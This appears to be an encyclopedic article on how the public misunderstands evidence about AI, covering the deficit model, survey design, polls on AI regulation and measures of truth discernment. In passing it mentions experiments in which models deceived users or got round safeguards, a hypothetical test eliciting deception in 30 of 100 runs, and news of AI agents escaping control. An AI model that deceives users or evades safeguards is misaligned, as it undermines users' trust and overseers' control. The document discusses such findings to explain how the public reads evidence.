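# Public misunderstanding of scientific evidence and the debate over AI risk and regulation

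## What counts as misunderstanding scientific evidence

Public understanding of science is a field of social research on what non-scientists know about science and how they judge it. Since the late 1950s, its researchers have relied largely on surveys that combine a short factual quiz with questions about attitudes. Much of their work concerns technologies that divided the public while governments were deciding what to do about them, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and research on human embryos. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now another such technology. The term AI risk covers present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, as well as possible loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. People who disagree about these risks often accuse one another of misunderstanding the evidence, but they can mean different things by that.

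The policy debate is mainly about which AI uses and systems the law should cover. Civil-rights groups and trade unions mostly want rules for AI already in use, such as audits of hiring and credit software, limits on face recognition, and notice to workers before an employer automates their jobs. They cite tests in which such software made more errors about some groups than about others, and estimates of jobs lost. Residents near planned data centres, which house the computers that run AI, want limits on construction and cite figures for electricity and water use. A number of AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want controls on the most capable models, such as outside testing before release, and some campaigners want to halt their development. They cite experiments in which models deceived users or got round safeguards, the pace of improvement, and forecasts of what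 stronger models could do. Many investors and developers answer that existing law already covers fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, that new duties would burden small firms most, and that a country that slows down will lose its lead to a rival. They cite estimates of productivity and medical gains, of compliance costs, and of how close Chinese companies are to catching up. These groups overlap, and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe and asked for some rules while opposing others.

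### Ignorance, false belief, faulty inference and different values

People whose view of AI a critic considers mistaken may have no belief on the point at issue, may hold a false one, or may know the relevant finding but draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may also have the facts right and simply want something different from what the critic wants.

People who have no belief about a subject still answer questions about it, so their lack of belief is easy to overlook. If a pollster asks what share of the country's electricity goes to data centres, a respondent who has never thought about it may simply pick one of the options. *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) calls such a person uninformed and reserves "misinformed" for people who firmly hold a false belief. A misperception, in the same sense, is a false belief held with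 some confidence. The difference matters for public opinion as a whole because guesses scatter and may cancel out across a large sample, whereas many misinformed people may share the same error and pull the collective view in one direction. Kuklinski and colleagues also expected the misinformed to resist correct facts more than the uninformed do.

Their own survey shows how hard it is to tell false beliefs from guesses. They interviewed 1,160 residents of Illinois about welfare payments and gave one group of about 300 a quiz of six facts, each with five options. Two-thirds got the easiest item wrong, and 90 per cent got the share of the federal budget that went to welfare wrong. Only 3 per cent answered more than half the items correctly. Blind guessing would produce similar results: about 80 per cent wrong on each item, and about 2 per cent of people with more than half right. The direction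 of the mistakes is better evidence of real misperception. On most items a sizeable majority erred in a way unfavourable to welfare, and people who erred that way on one item tended to do so on others, which would not happen if they were guessing at random.

When later researchers also asked people how sure they were, they counted fewer misperceptions. *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act*, which draws on two representative surveys about the American health-care law of 2010, counts only wrong answers that respondents felt confident about, and these were far less common than wrong answers in general. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions*, asked people the same questions more than once. Even respondents who said they were 100 per cent certain of a falsehood about climate change, vaccine side effects or COVID-19 deaths often gave a different answer later. Schulz and Nakamoto (2025),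 in *Understanding health knowledge failures*, argue that medicine should also distinguish uncertain people from misinformed people, because the two groups respond differently to communication and make different decisions. A headline that a large percentage of the public "believes" a falsehood about AI therefore deserves little weight unless the pollster also measured confidence.

Misperceptions about AI include both overestimates and underestimates. A person who is sure that one question to a chatbot uses as much electricity as a household does in a day is greatly overestimating it. Published estimates for an ordinary text query range from a fraction of a watt-hour to a few watt-hours, while a household uses several thousand watt-hours a day. A person who is sure that AI systems cannot write working software is just as wrong, and may therefore dismiss risks that depend on that ability.

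Faulty inference means drawing an unsupported conclusion from a true belief, so a factual quiz would not detect it. For example, a laboratory might build a scenario meant to tempt a model into deceiving its user, run it 100 times, and report deception in 30 runs. A newspaper reader who remembers the figure correctly might conclude that chatbots lie to their customers 30 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose the scenario because it was likely to bring out deception, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. The opposite mistake is as common. A second reader might learn that a test found no bad behaviour in 100 runs and conclude that the model is safe. But a model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of such runs would still produce 100 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty.

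Quizzes can also underestimate what people understand. In *Public Understanding of Science*, Ziman (1991) summarised early results from a British research programme and reported that most people did badly on direct questions about the nature of scientific inquiry but had an "excellent grasp" of the practical logic of testing a drug. They could reason about evidence without being able to describe the method.

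People can agree on the facts and still disagree because their values differ. For example, two members of a hospital board might read the same trial, in which an AI system found more tumours than the radiologists did overall but missed more of them in one ethnic minority. Both accept the results, but one wants to adopt the system at once because it would save more lives in total, while the other wants to wait until the gap closes because the hospital owes its patients equal care. Neither has misunderstood the evidence, so explaining the trial again would not resolve their disagreement.

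### Measurements, experiments and forecasts

A critic who calls a belief about AI false needs something to check it against. *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2020) counts as misperceptions both beliefs that evidence can show to be false and beliefs "unsupported by convincing and systematic evidence". *Misperceptions and Misinformation in Elections Campaigns* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, repeats Nyhan's examples, which are the beliefs that Osama bin Laden is still alive and that vaccines cause autism. The definition fits some claims about AI much better than others.

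Electricity use can be measured. Data centres have meters, and national totals come from adding up the readings and estimating any that are missing. Careful estimates still differ, because companies publish only part of what they know and analysts have to decide whether to include cooling and how to separate AI from other work done in the same buildings. But they are all estimates of an amount that exists today, so a claim far outside their range is a factual error.

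When researchers put a model through a fixed test and count what it does, they produce a record against which claims about the result can be checked. Someone who reports that the model failed in most runs, when it failed in three out of a hundred, has got the result wrong. Other researchers can repeat the test if they have access to the same version of the model, though small changes in wording may alter the outcome. People who understand the result can still disagree in good faith about what it implies for the model's behaviour in daily use.

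A forecast is different because the event that would settle it has not happened. Nobody can now show whether AI will remove a tenth of office jobs by 2035. Nyhan's other criterion, lack of convincing and systematic evidence, does not help much here. If it were applied strictly to an unprecedented event, a confident forecast of catastrophe and a confident forecast of safety would both count as misunderstandings, and people still would not know which outcome to think more likely.

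Waiting to see whether an event happens does not settle whether a 10 per cent forecast of it was right. Statisticians judge such forecasts in bulk, often with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and a low average over many questions marks a good record. Forecasts about jobs can build up a record because there are many occupations and many years, but forecasts of human extinction cannot, which is one reason experts' estimates of it remain so hard to judge.

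Some mistakes about forecasts can be identified before the outcome is known. A person can misreport what experts predicted, or base a prediction on a false premise about what current systems do. A person's probabilities can also contradict each other. For example, anyone who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of extinction from any cause over the same period at only 2 per cent, has made an arithmetic error. But a high or low estimate alone is not evidence of misunderstanding.

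### The deficit model

Scientists and officials have often attributed public opposition to ignorance. Sociologists call this explanation the deficit model, according to which people oppose scientists or a technology because they lack knowledge, and information would change their minds.

The model originated in the United States and Britain. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began regular surveys of public knowledge and attitudes in the 1970s, and the political scientist Jon D. Miller proposed an influential definition of scientific literacy in 1983. It required people to know basic facts, understand scientific method, reject superstitions such as astrology, and appreciate the good that science and technology had done. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research*, Bauer, Allum and Steve Miller (2007) object to the last requirement because it rules out knowledgeable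 critics of science by definition, when whether such people exist is an empirical question. A test of "AI literacy" would have the same problem if it gave marks for agreeing that AI does more good than harm, or for agreeing that AI is dangerous, because it would count an opinion as knowledge.

In Britain the main document was the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), written by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. It said that hostility or indifference to science weakened national industry, and urged scientists to treat communication with the public as a duty. Parallel British and American surveys soon afterwards seemed to confirm that such communication was needed. Ziman gives the average British score as about eleven out of twenty, on questions as simple as whether the earth goes round the sun, and the American result was similar.

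Nerlich's *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (2017) traced the term "deficit model" to a draft paper that the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988 to criticise what he saw as the conventional approach. Critics usually treat the Bodmer report as the source of the model, but Nerlich found no clear endorsement of it there. Bodmer's group denied that better understanding would guarantee the "right" decisions, and expected only that informed decisions would tend to be better. A reader of her post pointed her to a passage closer to the deficit model, where the group noted that people who knew more science gave basic research more support and concluded that scientists should explain its value. The label therefore fits the report loosely at best. By 1990 Ziman, who had sat on Bodmer's committee, was himself saying that a "simple 'deficit' model" could not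 account for the new research. A House of Lords committee criticised the model in 2000 and called for dialogue with the public. The Royal Society describes this change as pivotal in its 2026 report, which revisited Bodmer's themes.

Critics who rejected the model often rejected surveys too. Bauer and colleagues think this is a mistake, since researchers can use surveys to test the model as easily as to support it. Quizzes had already shown that many people know little textbook science, but that doesn't establish whether their lack of knowledge explains their attitudes. If it does, people who know more should on average have more favourable attitudes.

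### What the correlation is, and what it leaves open

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) ran the main test of that expectation in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They collected the raw data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Using raw data let them treat every survey in the same way and avoid relying on published studies, which tend to over-represent positive findings. They scored respondents in each survey on a quiz (for example, on whether lasers work by focusing sound waves) and on their attitudes to science in general or to a field such as nuclear power, genetic medicine or genetically modified food. They then estimated how much more favourable attitudes became as knowledge increased among people of the same age, sex and level of education, and pooled the resulting 499 estimates.

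The pooled standardised coefficient was 0.08, so a person one standard deviation above average in knowledge was, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation above average in approval. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 53rd. Treated as a simple correlation, the coefficient would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes. To allow for surveys they might have missed, Allum and colleagues added 200 hypothetical estimates of zero. The coefficient fell to 0.05 but remained statistically significant.

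The average hides large differences between topics. General knowledge was correlated with approval of science in general at 0.14, but it had practically no relation to views on genetically modified food and a slightly negative one to views on environmental science. When the quiz covered biology and genetics, higher scores did go with approval of genetically modified food, at roughly 0.07 based on the paper's coefficients. Differences between countries accounted for a surprisingly small share of the variation in the estimates, about a tenth.

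These results do not show that knowing more about science causes people to approve of it. The surveys questioned each person only once, so people who already liked science may have learned more about it for that reason. Trust in scientists, religious belief or interest in public affairs could also affect both quiz scores and attitudes, and controlling for age, sex and education does not remove those effects. Allum and colleagues said explicitly that they were not offering a causal explanation for their result.

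A small correlation also cannot show that knowledge is unimportant. Short quizzes measure knowledge badly, and random measurement error shrinks correlations towards zero. Information may also push people in opposite directions, which an average would hide. Allum and colleagues cite British work in which high knowledge of agricultural biotechnology was associated with strongly favourable views in some people and strongly unfavourable views in others. In the survey that Ziman described, people with better understanding were more supportive of new computers and more opposed to embryo research. To measure the effect of information, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it.

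A larger survey has since confirmed the pattern but not settled its cause. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 149,014 people in 144 countries and found a positive link in every country except Morocco. The standardised estimate was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14 for general attitudes. The measure of literacy, which Sturgis and colleagues themselves call sub-optimal, rested only on whether people counted the study of diseases as science, said they understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out, and had ever heard of a vaccine.

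Research on attitudes to AI gives the deficit model only partial support. *What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more worried about particular risks and uses. Better information may therefore fail to quiet critics of AI, and may give some of them better arguments.

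## What surveys show about public knowledge of AI and support for regulation

Pollsters quiz the public on how AI works and ask what governments should do about it. Most people do badly on the quizzes, while large majorities want some kind of government action. How badly people do and how large the majorities are depend heavily on which answers the pollsters offer.

### How a language model produces an answer

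Most of the quiz questions concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The chatbot's software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

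The probabilities come from training. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The finished weights are not a table of prewritten replies, and using the chatbot does not change them. Before release, developers usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which makes helpful answers more likely. The model can still produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

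### What people know about chatbots

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Respondents were given three accounts of how systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work, and only 24 per cent chose the right one. Random guessing would produce 33 per cent, and people who knew the answer would raise that figure. Chance cannot explain a result nine points lower in a sample this large, so many respondents must have found a wrong answer more convincing than the right one.

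The answer options help explain why. All three described the systems as very large models. According to the correct option, they "can predict patterns in texts, pictures and videos". Another option was that the models had become intelligent by copying how the human brain works. Someone who had read that chatbots run on neural networks, a design that engineers loosely based on the brain, might well have chosen that option. The third was that the models used elaborate predefined rules to understand the context and give plausible answers, which ended with a fair description of what users see. The questionnaire listed no "don't know" option, and a correct answer could earn a small bonus, so people who didn't know had a reason to guess. Battiston and colleagues asked how sure people were of their answers about robots and jobs, but not of this one, so it is unclear how many wrong answers were misperceptions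 and how many were guesses.

Americans also did badly on a similar question in August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a re-analysis of their data, gives the results for every option. Only 28 per cent knew that ChatGPT responds by using patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 45 per cent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background wrote each reply. Random guessing would give each option 25 per cent, so almost twice as many people chose the database as would have by guessing. Regular users of AI did no better, with 27 per cent right and 44 per cent choosing the database.

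These mistakes can affect how people judge the risks. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may trust a false one, assuming that somebody has checked it. A third of the Searchlight respondents thought that AI learns to write from rules that programmers wrote down. But when a chatbot explains how to commit a crime, its engineers have to retrain the model or put filters around it, and then test whether the change worked, because there is no written rule they can find and delete.

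The database answer has become partly true, however, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. A user who has seen one list its sources could reasonably say that it looks things up. The model still generates the reply token by token and can misreport what the web pages contain.

People know more about what chatbots get wrong than about how they work. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 74 per cent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definitive, and 53 per cent said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. The tendency of some respondents to agree with almost any statement does not explain these results, because 68 per cent disagreed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, and only 9 per cent agreed.

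Fewer people know the technical word for such errors. In the Searchlight data, 51 per cent knew that an AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up, while 21 per cent thought the word meant that it creates images in its mind. This resembles the British finding that people who could not describe scientific method could still reason about a drug trial. Someone deciding whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice needs to know that its answers can sound confident and still be wrong, but does not need to know what a token is.

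### Why "prediction" is an incomplete answer

A quiz answer that researchers mark as correct can still mislead. Lin lists the idea that language models are "just autocomplete" as one of six misconceptions. The idea starts from a true fact, that the models are trained to predict text, but the training task doesn't fully describe the product people use.

A finished AI product can do more than the phrase "predicting the next word" suggests. If a manager asks for a company's total sales over ten years, the model may write a short program. The surrounding software then runs the program on the company's records and returns the result to the model as new text. The model writes the program by predicting tokens, but the software calculates the total by running it. Lin describes such loops, in which a model's output triggers an action and the result goes into its next input, as a way for the system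 to control a series of decisions.

Prediction can also be difficult. The last line of a long calculation is hard to predict for a person or program that can't do the calculation. Training on such text therefore favours weights that can get the answer right, and describing a model's task as "prediction" doesn't by itself imply any obvious limit on what the model may learn to do.

A respondent could therefore choose the correct option in the survey by Battiston and colleagues, yet conclude without support that AI can't do anything dangerous because it only predicts words. The survey would still count the answer as correct. The opposite inference is also unsupported. Lin distinguishes competence at a task from agency, and warns against treating fluent text as evidence that a model has beliefs or desires.

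### Support for intervention, and what a speech does to it

Battiston and colleagues also asked, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" Among the 3,304 people in the control group, who had read nothing about the subject beforehand, 64 per cent said yes. The question did not specify the kind of intervention, so people could say yes if they wanted tax credits for innovative companies or taxes on firms that use robots, both of which were on the list of policies respondents saw next. Most of the reasons people gave concerned job losses, the need for rules or a general dislike of AI, so most of them probably had restrictions in mind.

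The other 8,114 respondents first read a short speech by an invented politician. In one version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote automation and AI. In another, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned the versions, and respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

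The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Starting from 64 per cent, support would be about 71, 68 and 61 per cent, so a clear majority wanted intervention whichever speech they had read. The effect of the optimistic speech is the least certain, because it is statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for respondents' characteristics.

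The pessimistic speech raised support by about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but in Germany the increase was under 3 points and could have been due to chance. The optimistic speech clearly reduced support only in the United States, by nearly 6 points.

The speeches changed the reasons people gave more than the policies they preferred. The share of respondents who mentioned job losses rose by 12 points after the pessimistic speech, and the share who argued for markets rose by 8 points after the optimistic one. Policy preferences changed less predictably. Reading any of the speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

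Almost 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3 per cent actually signed. The polling company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the questionnaire, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points, while the pessimistic speech had no clear effect.

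About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference between the groups in their support for intervention. With roughly 750 people in each group, this comparison would probably detect an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but could easily miss an effect half that size. The result is good evidence that most of the effect faded, though not that all of it did. Hearing a politician repeat the message for months might have more effect than reading a speech once.

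In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years, and 24 per cent expected it to increase them. Battiston and colleagues call the public "overly pessimistic", but their survey cannot show that a forecast is wrong, and economists also disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs.

### The American polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development and its dangers from 24 to 28 September 2026. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *64% of Americans think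 AI is moving too fast* (2026), Fortune's reprint of the Associated Press story, adds that 27 per cent thought the pace was "about right". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

A Fox News poll found almost the same distribution when it asked registered voters a slightly different question, about the use of AI rather than its development. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten thought it was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6 per cent thought it was too slow.

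Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports answers from adults to the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38 per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The combined 73 per cent who were very or somewhat concerned shows worry about a possibility, not how likely people think it is. Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may sensibly be somewhat concerned. Respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent).

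Most of the public seems to want AI companies to slow down but not to stop altogether. In a Quinnipiac poll with four options, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a poll from the same month, also describes public support for slowing development but not stopping it. Most respondents in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but many were optimistic about scientific advances.

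Differences in wording make it hard to compare one poll with another. To address this, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It includes only surveys with random samples, because people on online panels that anyone can join sometimes answer carelessly or dishonestly. As an example, Roser cites a poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it got 3 per cent.

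All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap varied widely. In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults and offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer. It was chosen by 37 per cent, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac's interviewers asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, with no middle option, and 55 per cent said more harm while 34 per cent said more good.

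The negative share was nearly the same in the two polls, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The questions differed in more than the middle option, since a person can worry about AI in general and still find it useful. But the comparison suggests that many people with mildly favourable views choose a middle answer when they can. A campaigner can accurately cite Pew to say that worried Americans outnumber enthusiasts by more than five to one, and an industry group can accurately cite Quinnipiac to say that a third of Americans expect AI to do them more good than harm.

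### Testing the polls for non-attitudes

Even a large majority in a survey may include non-attitudes, which are answers that people without a settled view give on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse developed the idea in the 1960s after finding that many Americans who answered the same policy question several times over four years changed their answers almost as if at random.

The best test is therefore to ask the same people the same question again and count how many change their answer. None of the published results on AI policy described here includes such a count. Battiston and colleagues questioned some of their respondents twice, but they report differences between groups, not whether individuals gave the same answer both times.

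Another test is how many people decline to give an opinion when a survey makes it easy to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everybody chose one of the three answers about pace, which add up to 99 per cent. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 29 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person. Battiston and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked about jobs in two ways. When people had to give a number for the effect of AI on employment, about nine in ten predicted a rise or a fall. When the same people had to describe the effects of AI and automation on work in their own words, about 30 per cent said they didn't know or wrote something that could not be classified. Some of them may not have wanted to type an answer, but others probably had no view.

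Some people who choose the middle of a survey scale may have mixed feelings about AI rather than no opinion. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 70 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 52 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Random answers from people with no opinion cannot alone explain the AP-NORC result. If these people had chosen evenly among the three answers, a third of them would have said "too slow". Only 8 per cent of the sample gave that answer, so people with no opinion could have been at most 24 per cent of respondents. Removing that many would still leave 56 per cent of the original sample saying "too fast". The calculation fails if people with no opinion instead repeat the mood they have picked up from the news. Their answers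 would then lean the same way as everyone else's, and only repeated interviews could identify them.

People also distinguish between uses of AI, which they would not do if they were answering at random or simply disliked technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19 per cent on the economy and 5 per cent on relations between the United States and China. Opinion has also been fairly steady. Quinnipiac found in March that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, and in September that 53 per cent did, even though the September poll followed widely reported warnings about AI agents escaping control.

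Results for smaller groups are less consistent. Eom and colleagues found that adults under 26 were the most likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society (57 per cent) and people over 65 the least likely (44 per cent). But in a June 2026 poll of likely voters, people over 65 were far more likely than those under 35 to be more concerned than excited about AI. The AP-NORC poll found greater concern among the young, while the Fox News poll found that older voters were more likely to think AI was moving too quickly. The polls used different questions and samples, but a single poll is not enough to show that one generation is the most afraid of AI.

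### Choosing between goals

Opinion polls usually let people support safety without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair and rate both. Each proposal gave priority to either innovation or safety, relied on either government or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. The survey covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

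Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Because the features vary independently, researchers can compare how often people choose proposals with a given feature, averaged over the other features. A respondent who likes safety but distrusts government may have to choose between a safer proposal with government control and a less safe one without it. Many such choices show how much each feature matters to people, which they might not be able to state themselves.

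Safety had the largest effect on respondents' choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. If both kinds appeared equally often, respondents chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. They also preferred government to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points in each case. Even the less popular options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so the choices show which kinds of regulation respondents preferred, rather than opposition to regulation.

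The preference for safety held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Americans preferred government control to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

These results are further evidence that people respond to the content of the proposals, because respondents who clicked at random would have chosen safety and innovation equally often. The choice experiment shows a much narrower lead for safety than a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported "independent safety standards" for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them. The lead is narrower partly because every proposal in the experiment included other features that people cared about. A real bill would also combine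 features, and some people who favour safety in general would reject it because of who would enforce it or how.

### From a general direction to a particular law

Across pollsters, samples and wordings, the American polls show that more people want restrictions than want AI companies left alone. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move quickly, even though the question included the common argument that moving quickly would keep the US ahead of countries like China. The level of support varies, partly with what a pollster calls the policy. *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats favoured "regulating AI", well below the 86 per cent who supported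 safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll.

Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that offered the same policies in different pairs. The institute used an online panel that people can join freely, so the exact percentages deserve caution, but the differences between questions are informative.

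| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 20% |
| A local data centre with AI safeguards or none at all | With safeguards 47%, none 38% | 15% |
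| A local data centre without AI rules or none at all | Without rules 21%, none 57% | 22% |

The ban in these questions was temporary and would have lasted until research showed that more powerful systems were safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban, but only 21 per cent did when the alternative was mandatory standards. Quinnipiac offered a similar pause as one of four options, and 30 per cent chose it. Advocates and opponents of halting advanced AI could therefore each cite a poll that appears to support them.

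Respondents could give these answers without being confused. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose a ban over no regulation but standards over a ban. The overall results fit that order, and the answers about data centres follow the same logic. The percentage in favour of a ban is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the other option was.

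The wording of each option may also have influenced people's choices. The institute's standards option mentioned preventing AI from being used to make biological weapons and from evading human control. Its no-regulation option placed responsibility for illegal activity on users, and very few people chose it. Opponents of regulation would probably have included a warning in that option that regulation could raise costs for small firms or slow medical research.

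Most questions also leave out the details that legislators argue about. In the institute's survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question included no description of how it would work. It could mean a control built into computer chips, a company's power to cut off access to its model, or a way to shut down the electricity supply to a data centre. Each would cost different people different amounts, and a voter who agreed with the general idea might oppose all three. Likewise, the 64 per cent in the survey by Battiston and colleagues who wanted politicians to intervene might oppose particular measures. Legislators can take such results as evidence that many voters want them to act, but would need to ask separately which companies voters want a law to cover and what penalties they would accept.

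Opinion is most divided over who should make and enforce the rules. Balara reports little agreement on this among Fox News respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20 per cent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar states from regulating it. Many people who want government action also doubt that the government can do it well. In the Fox News poll on the pace of AI, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither major party to handle it.

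## How well people tell true claims from false ones

Few people study AI, so most have to judge the claims about it that they come across in the news, on social media or in conversation. A factual quiz measures what people already know, but not how well they judge new claims. To measure that, psychologists show people a mixture of true and false news headlines and ask how accurate each one is. People who rate the true headlines as more accurate than the false ones have some truth discernment.

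A test of how well people tell true claims from false ones needs to include both, because someone who distrusted all news would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false headlines. *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news. In 36 per cent of them, the participants who saw fake news saw no real news, so those studies cannot show whether people could tell the two apart or just distrusted news in general.

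### Separating discernment from response bias

Response bias is a general tendency to judge claims true, or to judge them false, regardless of whether they are true. Psychologists separate it from discernment using signal detection theory, a method they first used to study perception. They start with the hit rate (H), which is the share of true headlines a person judges true, and the false alarm rate (F), which is the share of false headlines the person judges true.

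The theory assumes that every headline strikes the reader as more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, because some true stories sound absurd and some invented ones sound likely. The reader sets a threshold somewhere on this scale and calls everything above it true. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, researchers can work out from H and F how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

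d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures discernment. It is 0 for someone who accepts true and false headlines equally often, and it rises as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, measures response bias, and is positive for someone who leans towards answering "false" and negative for someone who leans towards "true".

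*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) gives an example that shows why researchers need both numbers. Suppose participants in one study accept 50 per cent of true headlines and 20 per cent of false ones, while participants in another accept 80 per cent and 50 per cent. The gap is 30 points and d′ is 0.84 in both studies, but c is +0.42 in the first, more suspicious group and −0.42 in the second, more trusting one. Each group performs at chance on one kind of headline, the suspicious group on true ones and the trusting group on false ones.

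*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants judged 68.5 per cent of true headlines and 67.2 per cent of false ones correctly. The hit rate is therefore 0.685 and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.672, or 0.328. Since z(0.685) is about 0.48 and z(0.328) is about −0.45, d′ is 0.48 + 0.45 = 0.93. The criterion is −½ × (0.48 − 0.45), or about −0.02. Participants did well above chance and had almost no bias towards answering "true" or "false".

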